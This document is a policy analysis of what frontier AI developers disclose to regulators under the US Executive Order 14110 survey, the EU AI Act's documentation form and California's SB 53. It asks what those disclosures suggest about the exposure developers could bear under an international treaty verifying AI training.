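# What AI developers already disclose to regulators, and what it shows about the exposure they can bear

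## When a disclosure is evidence of tolerable exposure

Since 2023, the United States, the European Union and California have each required the companies that build the most capable AI models to report facts about how they build or test them. The reports serve domestic regulation, but they also bear on the harder problem of verifying an international treaty that limited AI training. Such a treaty would need inspectors, who would have to learn something about the work of private developers, and these developers already warn that much milder rules expose their secrets. Their current disclosures to regulators seem to indicate how much they could bear to show an inspector.

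How much an inspector would need to see depends on the treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider what inspectors might do if the United States and China were checking on each other. To learn where the AI chips are, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. To confirm that known chips are not being used for a forbidden training run, they would want a log of the chips' work and perhaps the right to re-run samples of it. They might also need to confirm that a model's test results are genuine.

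*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a scheme that starts from declarations, a developer's own unchecked statements about its computing hardware and training runs. These would include the models, training data and code. Developers would submit the material through technology that lets a verifier test it without reading it, though Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. They note that past arms control needed verification methods that did not leak military secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. Until the protective technology is reliable, much depends on how much exposure developers can tolerate.

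### The facts at stake

A large language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. In a training run, thousands of chips repeat one step for weeks or months. The model predicts the next token, a program measures how far off the prediction was, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The final values of these numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the product and can run it without paying for the training. Baker and colleagues therefore count weights, along with algorithms, as an AI company's core intellectual property.

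Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold for the EU's strictest rules on such models. A rival who knows the compute and the number of parameters can calculate the number of tokens, so a figure that looks harmless alone may reveal another when combined with one the developer disclosed a year earlier.

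These numbers are useful to competitors. Training compute indicates what the run cost and, combined with the model's scores on public tests, how efficient the developer's methods are. A competitor can use the parameter count to estimate what the model costs to run, which gives some indication of the developer's profit margins. The token count shows how much data the developer thought worth collecting and cleaning. With all of these numbers, a competitor can copy the proportions of a successful run and skip some of the failed experiments that led to it.

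The data mixture is the list of sources in the training data, such as web pages, computer code, books and licensed archives, and the share that each contributes. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), Elon Musk's AI company xAI argued in a lawsuit against California that developers invest heavily in finding good sources that competitors are not using. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, points out a security risk as well, since even a high-level account of how a developer collects data can help an attacker plant manipulated material where the developer will pick it up, a technique called data poisoning.

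Training methods cover the model's architecture (how its calculations fit together), the algorithm that adjusts its parameters and the many settings developers choose along the way. Much of this is know-how that no document fully records. Musser argues that AI progress comes more from such know-how, data curation, management techniques and spending on computing than from definable inventions. Methods are probably the easiest secret to steal, because a rival with its own chips can use a good idea as soon as it hears of it.

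Safety test results record how far a model could help someone carry out, say, a cyberattack, and how often its safeguards fail. If the results become public before the model is released, competitors learn early what it can do and attackers get a list of its weak points.

Baker and colleagues judge that knowing who owns which computing clusters is less directly useful to a competitor than knowing what ran on them. An enemy could use this information to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

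### Exposure and trade secrets

Exposure here means what a recipient of disclosed information can learn about a developer's secrets, and the harm that could follow. It depends on the recipient as much as on the information. For example, a competing laboratory can learn far more from a parameter count than a consumer can.

Tolerated exposure is exposure that a developer continues to accept in practice, whether or not the law compels it. Every company that sells access to a model tolerates some. Musser describes distillation, in which an outsider collects a model's answers and uses them to train a smaller model that behaves similarly, for far less money. Developers know about distillation and sell access anyway, because that is how they earn revenue. Tolerated exposure can therefore be harmful, but the developer puts up with the harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of something else.

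"Trade secret" is a narrower, legal term. Article 39 of the WTO agreement on intellectual property sets an international standard with three conditions: the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The federal definition in the U.S. Code (2021) is much the same. Unlike a patent or a copyright, a trade secret loses its protection when it becomes public. AI companies still rely on trade secrecy because, as Musser explains, copyright and patents are poorly suited to what they want to protect. Weights are produced by a mathematical process, so they lack the human author that copyright requires, and an algorithm described in general terms may be too abstract to patent.

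A fact can create exposure without being a trade secret. The location of a data centre, for example, may matter more to a hostile air force than to any competitor. Trade secrets given to a government are also not always protected. Article 39 requires governments to protect the undisclosed test data that companies must submit to get certain new medicines and farm chemicals approved, but it has no equivalent clause for AI.

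### What conduct can show

In July 2025 Google announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the EU's AI law. In the announcement, *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google also warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could chill the development of AI in Europe. At that point Meta was the only large American technology company to have refused to sign, according to Euronews (2025). Anyone judging how much exposure Google can bear has to weigh the warning against the signature. The warning was easy to make, and a company has an obvious motive to overstate the harm if complaints might soften the rules.

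Economists infer what someone prefers from what that person chooses, a method known as revealed preference. In the simplest version set out by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, option X counts as at least as good as option Y if the person picks X when Y was also available. Some philosophers deny that an institution has preferences in the sense that a human does, but the method can still be applied if the institution's behaviour follows a pattern that observers can read as choice. Google could have refused to sign, as Meta did, so Google's signature is evidence that signing was at least as good for it as refusing, all things considered.

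When a company accepts exposure to a regulator, this shows only that the harm from exposure is no greater than what the company gains by accepting it, such as access to customers or an easier relationship with the regulator. That gain is often large. If it is access to the whole European market, the harm could be very large and the company would still comply.

A company's beliefs also complicate the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that complex choices depend on what people expect to result as well as what they want. A company may file a detailed report because it trusts the agency to guard it, or because it expects nobody to check what it left out. If that expectation proves wrong, the company may refuse next time. This is why the definition of tolerated exposure includes the words "goes on accepting". A third filing, made after the company has seen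 what happened to the first two, is better evidence than the first.

The range of options can change a person's choice. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a guest who would stay for tea leaves when the host offers tea or cocaine, because the guest has learned something about the host. A developer might likewise answer a narrow question about its computing hardware but balk at the same question from an inspector who also asks for the weights.

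### Five questions for each disclosure

For these reasons the bare fact that a company disclosed something proves little. How much it proves depends on the answers to five questions.

1. *Which fact does the developer disclose, and how precisely?* Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, observes that companies find it easier to claim trade secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details than for general descriptions, because a competitor can copy the details directly. A developer can say that it filters its training data without giving away a filter that works unusually well. Numbers behave in the same way. If a developer gives its compute and its parameter count only to within a factor of ten each, the token count that a rival derives from them could lie anywhere in a hundredfold range.

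2. *Who receives it, and under what duty of secrecy?* Publication destroys a trade secret. A confidential filing exposes the developer only to the agency's staff and to anyone who breaks into the agency's files. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor drew a similar line in 1984, in a separate opinion in a U.S. Supreme Court case about pesticide data that the company Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. A company that accepts use of its secrets inside an agency, she wrote, has not necessarily accepted their publication. She added that internal use might hurt Monsanto at home but left its position in foreign markets undisturbed. An AI developer could not take that comfort from a treaty inspector who might report to a rival state.

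3. *Does the recipient get it before or after training?* A plan filed before a training run tells a rival what is coming and leaves months to respond. After release, outsiders can test the model for themselves, and the facts about it lose value as newer models replace it. But a treaty that limits training needs information early, since a report that arrives after a forbidden run can only record the breach. A company's willingness to describe finished models is therefore weak evidence that it would describe planned ones.

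4. *Did the law compel the disclosure, or did the developer volunteer it?* A developer that volunteers information picks what to give. The gift suggests that this particular fact is cheap to reveal, and it leaves open how the developer would feel about the facts it kept back. Compulsion reaches those facts, but obedience may show only that a fine or the loss of a market would have cost more. The line between the two is not sharp. In the Monsanto case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* treated the handing over of data as voluntary where a company knew the conditions and wanted the economic advantages of registering its product. Hattingh thinks that California could defend its law on publishing training-data summaries along these lines, as a condition of doing business in the state. The argument is weaker for models that developers had already released, because the law reaches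 back to 2022 and nobody can now decide to have stayed out.

5. *How did the firm respond, and did any harm follow?* A company can sign, redact, sue or withdraw its product, and some do more than one of these. In its suit against that California law, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. One day after suing, the company posted a limited summary of its own, which it described as revealing no trade secrets. So xAI tolerated a thin disclosure while fighting a fuller one. According to PPC Land (2026), a federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law, partly because xAI had described its secrets too generally and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique. xAI has appealed. OpenAI and Anthropic, Hattingh notes, published their summaries. Harm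 is the hardest part to observe. A rival that profits from a leaked filing has every reason to keep quiet, and the developer may never find out, so a year or two without a reported leak counts for little.

Most of the evidence comes from three reporting regimes. The first is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The second is the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025, and the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply that August. The Act uses that term for models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The third is SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, which California enacted in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026.

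## October 2023 to January 2025: training runs reported to the US Commerce Department

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 also affected private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The full text, in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), defines this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

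### What the order required

Developers had to report any current or planned activities related to training such models, and the physical and digital security of the training process. They also had to report who owned the weights, who possessed them and how they were protected, but the weights themselves stayed with the company.

They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and describe what they had done about the problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results they had on four dangers: helping people obtain or use biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies did not have to run these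 tests, so one that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it.

A separate clause required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest rules. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots and would have fallen below the general threshold.

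Owners had to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data centre, communicated at over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed took roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual training chip of the time, running in the number format most developers used. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of full speed, so the same work would take about a month. The owner of a cluster half that size could do the run in about two months without reporting the cluster, though the developer would still have to report the run.

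The phrase "planned activities related to training" in Section 4.2 was broad enough for Commerce to ask about parameter counts, token counts, data mixtures or training methods, although the section mentioned none of these. The exposure the order created therefore depended on what officials chose to ask.

### The power to ask and the promise of secrecy

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the President steer industry for national defence, to compel answers. Section 705 of the Act allows the President to demand information, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's premises. This includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, according to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The power had been delegated to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which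 also runs export controls.

The Bureau had mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries. Bullock (2024) notes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that the Bureau had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 702*, which governs these surveys, a company that gives only totals where the survey requires specific figures has not complied. A company also cannot withhold information because of a confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier. If a company refuses to answer, the Bureau can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

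Section 705, as published on GovInfo, also protects information that companies hand over if the President deems it confidential or the company requests confidential treatment. The Bureau's regulation goes further and treats every survey answer as confidential, whether or not the company asks. Anyone who wilfully publishes or discloses an answer faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to give one.

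The one exception is that the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau may release an answer after determining that keeping it secret would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. The company has no say in that decision under the regulation. The regulation also does not specify whether passing an answer to another federal agency counts as disclosure. That omission matters because the order required companies to inform "the Federal Government", and because the Bureau conducts such surveys at the request of the Defense Department and other agencies. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that its answers would not become public, but had less reason to be sure which officials would read them.

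### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau sent its survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. According to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the survey was meant to give the government key information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies. On January 29, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed that developers now had to report on their most powerful systems and that large clusters also had to be reported.

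The best evidence of what the Bureau asked comes from SIIA (2024), a software industry association that later suggested improvements to the questions. Its suggestions imply that the Bureau collected scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's general performance. The Bureau also seems to have asked about tests for dangerous capabilities, when a company would pause development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA wanted companies to be able to give longer explanations, so some questions probably called for short answers.

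SIIA also said that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, agreed on principles for calculating training compute only after the survey went out. So the figures in the first answers may not be comparable. For example, a company that counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation reports half as much compute as a company that counts them as two.

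Officials did not say who had answered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* described the respondents only as major AI developers and compute providers. In October 2024 the Commerce Department stated in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* that companies had told it about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. This is the strongest public evidence that the reporting happened, but it comes from a department listing its own achievements. It does not include the number of companies or indicate whether any had refused or answered only in part.

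In *AI disclosures*, the reporter Holmes (2024) asked NIST for everything that companies had submitted under section 4.2, naming Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Holmes expected these companies to have reported, but the request does not establish that they did. The published correspondence contains a reply from NIST but no company records. Holmes had also sent the request to NIST, although the Bureau ran the survey.

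Although the order required information "on an ongoing basis", companies seem to have answered only once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the exercise a "pilot survey". The rule that the Bureau proposed that September would have made companies report whatever had changed since the survey, which suggests that they had not been sending regular updates.

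The Bureau wrote in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use", and it put the number of companies over the thresholds for models or clusters at between zero and 15. The reports on models in that first year must therefore have dealt largely with plans and training in progress rather than finished models. Such information is more sensitive than facts about a product already on sale.

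### The quarterly rule

The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, would have made the survey a regular requirement. Every quarter, a company would have had to email the Bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, was acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have had to cover everything planned up to October 15.

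The Bureau would then send detailed questions about everything on the order's list, though the questions "may not be limited to" it. The company would have 30 days to answer, then 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to clarify any unclear ones. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

For a run planned well ahead, this schedule would have given the government its first notice three to six months before training started, usually leaving time to get answers to the detailed questions as well. But a company that decided in late April to start training in May could have waited until July 15 to report the run, after training had begun.

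The rule would also have changed what counted as a large cluster:

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Biological-sequence models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No condition |
| Network speed of a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
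| Capacity of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Plans | No time limit | The next six months |

Removing the location condition would have stopped companies from avoiding reporting by spreading a cluster over several buildings, but the higher network speed threshold would have excluded clusters with slower connections. Sparsity is a shortcut that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often quote speeds that assume it, and those speeds can be twice what a developer gets in ordinary training. The proposal also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

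Commerce never brought the rule into force, so no company had to file a quarterly notice. The rule would have added a section 702.7 to the Bureau's survey regulations, but they still ended at section 702.6 on July 20, 2026, according to eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of the regulations.

### Objections and replies

The Bureau accepted comments on the rule until October 11, 2024. Major developers had already answered the survey by then, so their objections and those of their trade associations are more informative than predictions would have been.

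Most of the industry's complaints were about how much work the reporting would take. The Bureau had estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. SIIA replied that, in its members' experience, quarterly reports would take considerably longer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) explained that each report would need lawyers and people who run the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, and forecast customers' demand for computing. The Chamber wanted annual reports. SIIA and CCIA (2024), another technology association, would have accepted reports once or twice a year, and CCIA wanted 60 days to answer follow-up questions.

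Less frequent reporting would have given the government much less advance warning. If companies reported once a year and still looked only six months ahead, a run that started seven months after one report would not appear until the next, when it had already been going for five months. Nothing in the comments suggests that the associations wanted this effect. But a developer's willingness to report its plans is much less useful to a regulator if training runs can start before they are reported.

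The associations also worried about security. The Bureau proposed to receive notices by email. SIIA objected that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email would not protect the notice from an attacker with access to the inbox. SIIA wanted the Bureau to keep the information in an isolated system with strict access controls, and to collect only what it needed for national defence. All three associations asked for assurance that nobody could obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that Holmes had used.

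The Bureau had partly anticipated these concerns. It called the information "extremely sensitive", promised to protect it under the Defense Production Act and asked for advice on storing it. CCIA welcomed the promise but still wanted to see the security procedures. That request was reasonable, because the Act's criminal penalties may deter an official from leaking a file but do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. The Bureau would naturally have responded in a final rule, but it never issued one.

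Neither SIIA's letter nor the officials' statements about the AI survey mention a leak from it, although the letter does refer to recent breaches of information held by the government. A leak could still have gone unnoticed, because the public does not know who answered the survey or what they wrote, so outsiders might not recognise a leaked answer.

The leading developers said less about secrecy in their comments than their warnings elsewhere might suggest. According to Bullock, who read the comments, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, some changes to the definitions and secure handling of sensitive information. OpenAI went further, asking the Bureau to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This wording comes almost exactly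 from the order, so OpenAI was in effect asking the government to keep to its stated purpose. Bullock found that none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting itself.

The most fundamental objections came from groups that would not have had to report anything. Thomas Kimbrell of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, warned that the rule would place "sensitive proprietary information at risk" and extend government oversight into areas where the government had no clear authority. The group argued that the Defense Production Act was meant for emergencies and that AI was not one. In January 2024 it had already sued for records of why the administration had used the Act (Americans for Prosperity, 2024). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that demands for information had little to do with the Act's traditional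 aims, such as boosting production and building stockpiles.

Bullock reports that several prominent Republican elected officials also called the order's use of the Act unlawful. Their view had some basis in how the administration described its aims. Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024) recounts that Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, told the press that regulators wanted to know AI systems were safe before the public got them. In the proposed rule, however, the Bureau wrote mostly about defence manufacturers, which would need reliable models for aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity.

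Bullock thinks the critics were wrong about the law. Section 705 is broadly worded, and nothing in it limits the government to one-off surveys. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include energy and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes well beyond weapons production. Bullock concedes that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the rule but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

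Other comments concerned what the Bureau should collect. ITIF argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that a model's capabilities are a better guide to its risk than the compute used to train it. It also asked the Bureau to adapt the requirements for open models. Anyone can download these models' weights, so asking who possesses them would produce no useful answer. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for the Bureau to collect more information. It proposed a registry of chips and a confidential channel for employees, both of which would have helped the government check companies' declarations against other sources.

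### The rescission

President Trump had promised to repeal the order and did so in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The repeal removed the instruction on which the proposed rule was based.

Commerce could in principle still send AI developers another survey without a new order from the President. A 2025 Federal Register notice describes the Bureau's industry surveys as mandatory and bases them on the Defense Production Act and two older executive orders. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, a later order on frontier AI that is at issue in Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), led to a different arrangement.

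The public does not know what Commerce did with the answers it already held. The rescission did not make them public, because the Act and the Bureau's regulation protect them, not the order. It also created no duty under those rules to destroy them. Companies had given information to one administration and had to trust the next one with it. Anyone designing a longer-lasting scheme would have to expect the same problem, since developers that share their plans cannot choose who will run the agency two years later.

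### What one round of answers is worth

The American case provides rare evidence that companies told a government about large training runs before they happened. The EU's AI Act also requires some advance notification, but US officials said they had actually received plans. Developers also reported their clusters, and the order entitled the government to know where these were. No leading developer is known to have gone to court to avoid reporting, although the legal arguments were circulating widely and a company directly subject to the duty would have been the natural plaintiff.

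The maximum fine of $10,000 cannot have persuaded companies worth billions to comply. The threat of prison for wilful refusal was more serious, as was the prospect of a public quarrel with a government that is both a regulator and a customer. Bullock's simpler explanation is that the leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. If that is right, the survey added little to the exposure they had chosen to accept, and their compliance shows that they could tolerate this exposure at the time.

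But companies answered only one survey, knowing that the order might not outlast the next election, so their answers cannot show that they would have kept accepting such disclosure. It is also unclear how much they disclosed. An answer such as "we plan to train a model above the threshold this year" would have given the Bureau little that an attentive journalist did not know, while a start date, a location and a compute budget would have revealed a great deal. The survey rules favoured specific answers, but without the questionnaire or the replies, outsiders cannot tell which kind the Bureau received.

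The main limit of this evidence is who received the reports. The Bureau wrote that it wanted the information partly to judge whether the government should "stimulate development" of these models, and it wanted American companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. A developer that described its next training run was disclosing it to an agency that mostly hoped the run would succeed, and whose staff could go to prison for passing the details on. A treaty inspector would instead use the description to decide whether the run was allowed.

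## 2024 to August 2025: what the EU has developers record about compute and design

Under the EU's AI Act, American developers are accountable to a foreign regulator, which is closer to what a treaty would require of them than answering their own Commerce Department's survey. Since August 2, 2025, the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied to any company that puts a new model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The rules cover far more models than the American order did. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

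Article 53 of the Act makes developers keep two sets of documentation. One is for regulators, meaning the AI Office and the national authorities that enforce other parts of the Act. The other is for downstream providers, the firms that build a model into their own products.

### From the law to the form

The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what regulators may see about every general-purpose model, including its architecture, number of parameters, training methods and the reasons for key design choices. The list also covers the type, origin and amount of data, the compute, the training time and the energy consumption. The annex sets no level of precision, and the documentation need only be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a developer could argue that a round number is enough.

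The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, is much more specific. In the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to documenting a fixed list of facts by the time they put a model on the European market. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* sets out that list, with a minimum precision for each number, a recommended length for most descriptions, and boxes that mark who may see each item. For the facts of most interest to a competitor, it sets these levels:

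| | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and hardware-days, one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
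| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Compute used to run a sample task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Architecture | About 20 words | About 20 words | About 20 words |
| Training process | About 400 words | About 400 words | Nothing |
| How the developer cleaned and processed data | About 300 words | About 300 words | About 300 words |

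A hardware-day is one chip working for one day, and developers count each type of chip separately. They record compute to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A national authority would see only 10^25 for that model, and the same for a model that took half as much compute. The top range for parameters is anything over a trillion, so the largest models all fall in the same range.

Downstream providers learn the least. The AI Act's Annex XII lists the "number of parameters" among the things they should receive, but under the form they get only a range. This caution makes sense because a popular model can have thousands of business customers, some of whom will be competitors. Anything a developer tells all of them is close to public, even if confidentiality rules cover it.

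The 20 words on architecture reveal little, since the form's example is "a transformer architecture", which describes almost every large language model. The 400 words on the training process could reveal much more, as could another 200 on why the developer made its main choices. But the form's sample answer has only textbook detail. It describes training the model to predict the next word with a standard algorithm, then training it further on examples of what people prefer. A developer that wrote at this level would describe its methods without giving a competitor anything to copy, though it would find it harder to be vague about the numbers.

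### What the numbers reveal together

The European Commission offers developers two ways to work out training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, and H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the chips achieve on average. The second starts from the model, and is the rule of thumb from the first section:

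C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models are sparse, meaning they send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. For sparse models, P has to be the number of active parameters, those the model uses on a given token.

A developer needs only one of the two formulas to fill in the form, but a reader of the completed form can use both to solve for quantities that the form has no field for. One of the Commission's anonymised examples is a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A reader who knew only the compute and the number of tokens could divide 7.5 × 10^22 by 6 × 3.3 × 10^12 to recover the parameter count.

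For a dense model this adds nothing, since the AI Office can see the parameter count anyway. A sparse model gives away more. Take an invented one whose developer records 1.2 trillion parameters in total, 1.0 × 10^13 tokens, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 3 × 10^5 days on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Then:

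active parameters ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.0 × 10^13) = 200 billion

utilisation ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^5 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 47 per cent

The model uses a sixth of its parameters on each token, a design choice that the developer need not include in the 20-word description. The active parameters largely determine what the model costs to run. Utilisation shows how well the developer's engineers keep chips busy. A company that reaches 50 per cent utilisation gets over 40 per cent more training out of the same chips than one that reaches 35 per cent.

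Rounding hides utilisation better than it hides the number of active parameters. With compute and tokens given to two significant figures, the invented model must have between about 183 and 209 billion active parameters. But 3 × 10^5 hardware-days could mean anything from 250,000 to 350,000, so utilisation could be between 38 and 59 per cent, a range wide enough to hide the difference between an ordinary engineering team and an excellent one.

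The calculation can also go wrong. Developers record the size of their dataset, and some train on the same data many times. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. A reader who took 61 billion as the token count would conclude that the model had over 400 billion parameters. For the most capable models, the compute figure also includes work other than the main training run, such as generating private synthetic data, so the active parameter count would look too high. The utilisation figure also depends on the number format, because chips have a higher peak speed in less precise formats.

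Developers also record how much compute the model needs for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and this figure avoids most of these problems. Since producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, the invented model would need about 4.0 × 10^16 FLOP, and dividing by 200,000 gives its 200 billion active parameters. National authorities can also see this figure to two significant figures. From training compute and tokens alone, they could place the invented model's active parameters only within a roughly sixteenfold range, so the sample-task figure removes much of the protection that the coarser columns provide. The energy figure has a similar effect, because a national authority that knew which chips the developer used could estimate the hardware-days from it, and from those the compute, much more closely than to an order of magnitude.

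The overlap is useful to a regulator, although nothing in the Code suggests that its drafters intended it. A developer that understated its compute would also have to adjust its tokens, hardware-days, energy and sample task to match. An inspector could question a run whose figures implied 90 per cent utilisation, or 5 per cent. However, the check works only on declared runs, and consistent numbers can still be false. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats verifying declared and undeclared training runs as an unsolved challenge. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check claims about compute use. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they argued the Act's most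 demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

### Kept on file until someone asks

Most of the form stays with the developer. Downstream providers get their parts without asking, and a developer must answer a justified question from one of them within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The AI Office and the national authorities get nothing from the form until the AI Office requests it, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only items strictly necessary for the regulator's task at the time. Developers must keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after putting the model on the market.

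Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office can request "any additional information" that it needs for its work, beyond what is on the form. The form therefore lists only the minimum that a developer might have to hand over.

The AI Office could not compel answers until its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A developer that documented a model in September 2025 could therefore keep the whole file in-house for almost a year. Until August 2026, then, the form shows what developers were willing to write down for a regulator that might ask, but not that they had let the regulator read it.

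The AI Office did receive some information informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues", begun in 2025, in which providers told the Office how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission does not say whether providers also shared compute or design figures.

Article 78 of the Act requires those who receive developers' information to keep it confidential, trade secrets in particular, and to protect it with adequate and effective cybersecurity measures. The cybersecurity duty partly addresses the concerns of the American trade associations, which worried more about hackers than about indiscreet officials. But "adequate" leaves the standard open, and a request on behalf of a national authority creates another set of files that an intruder could find. The requirement to justify each request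 probably does more to limit exposure, because it can reduce how much information regulators hold.

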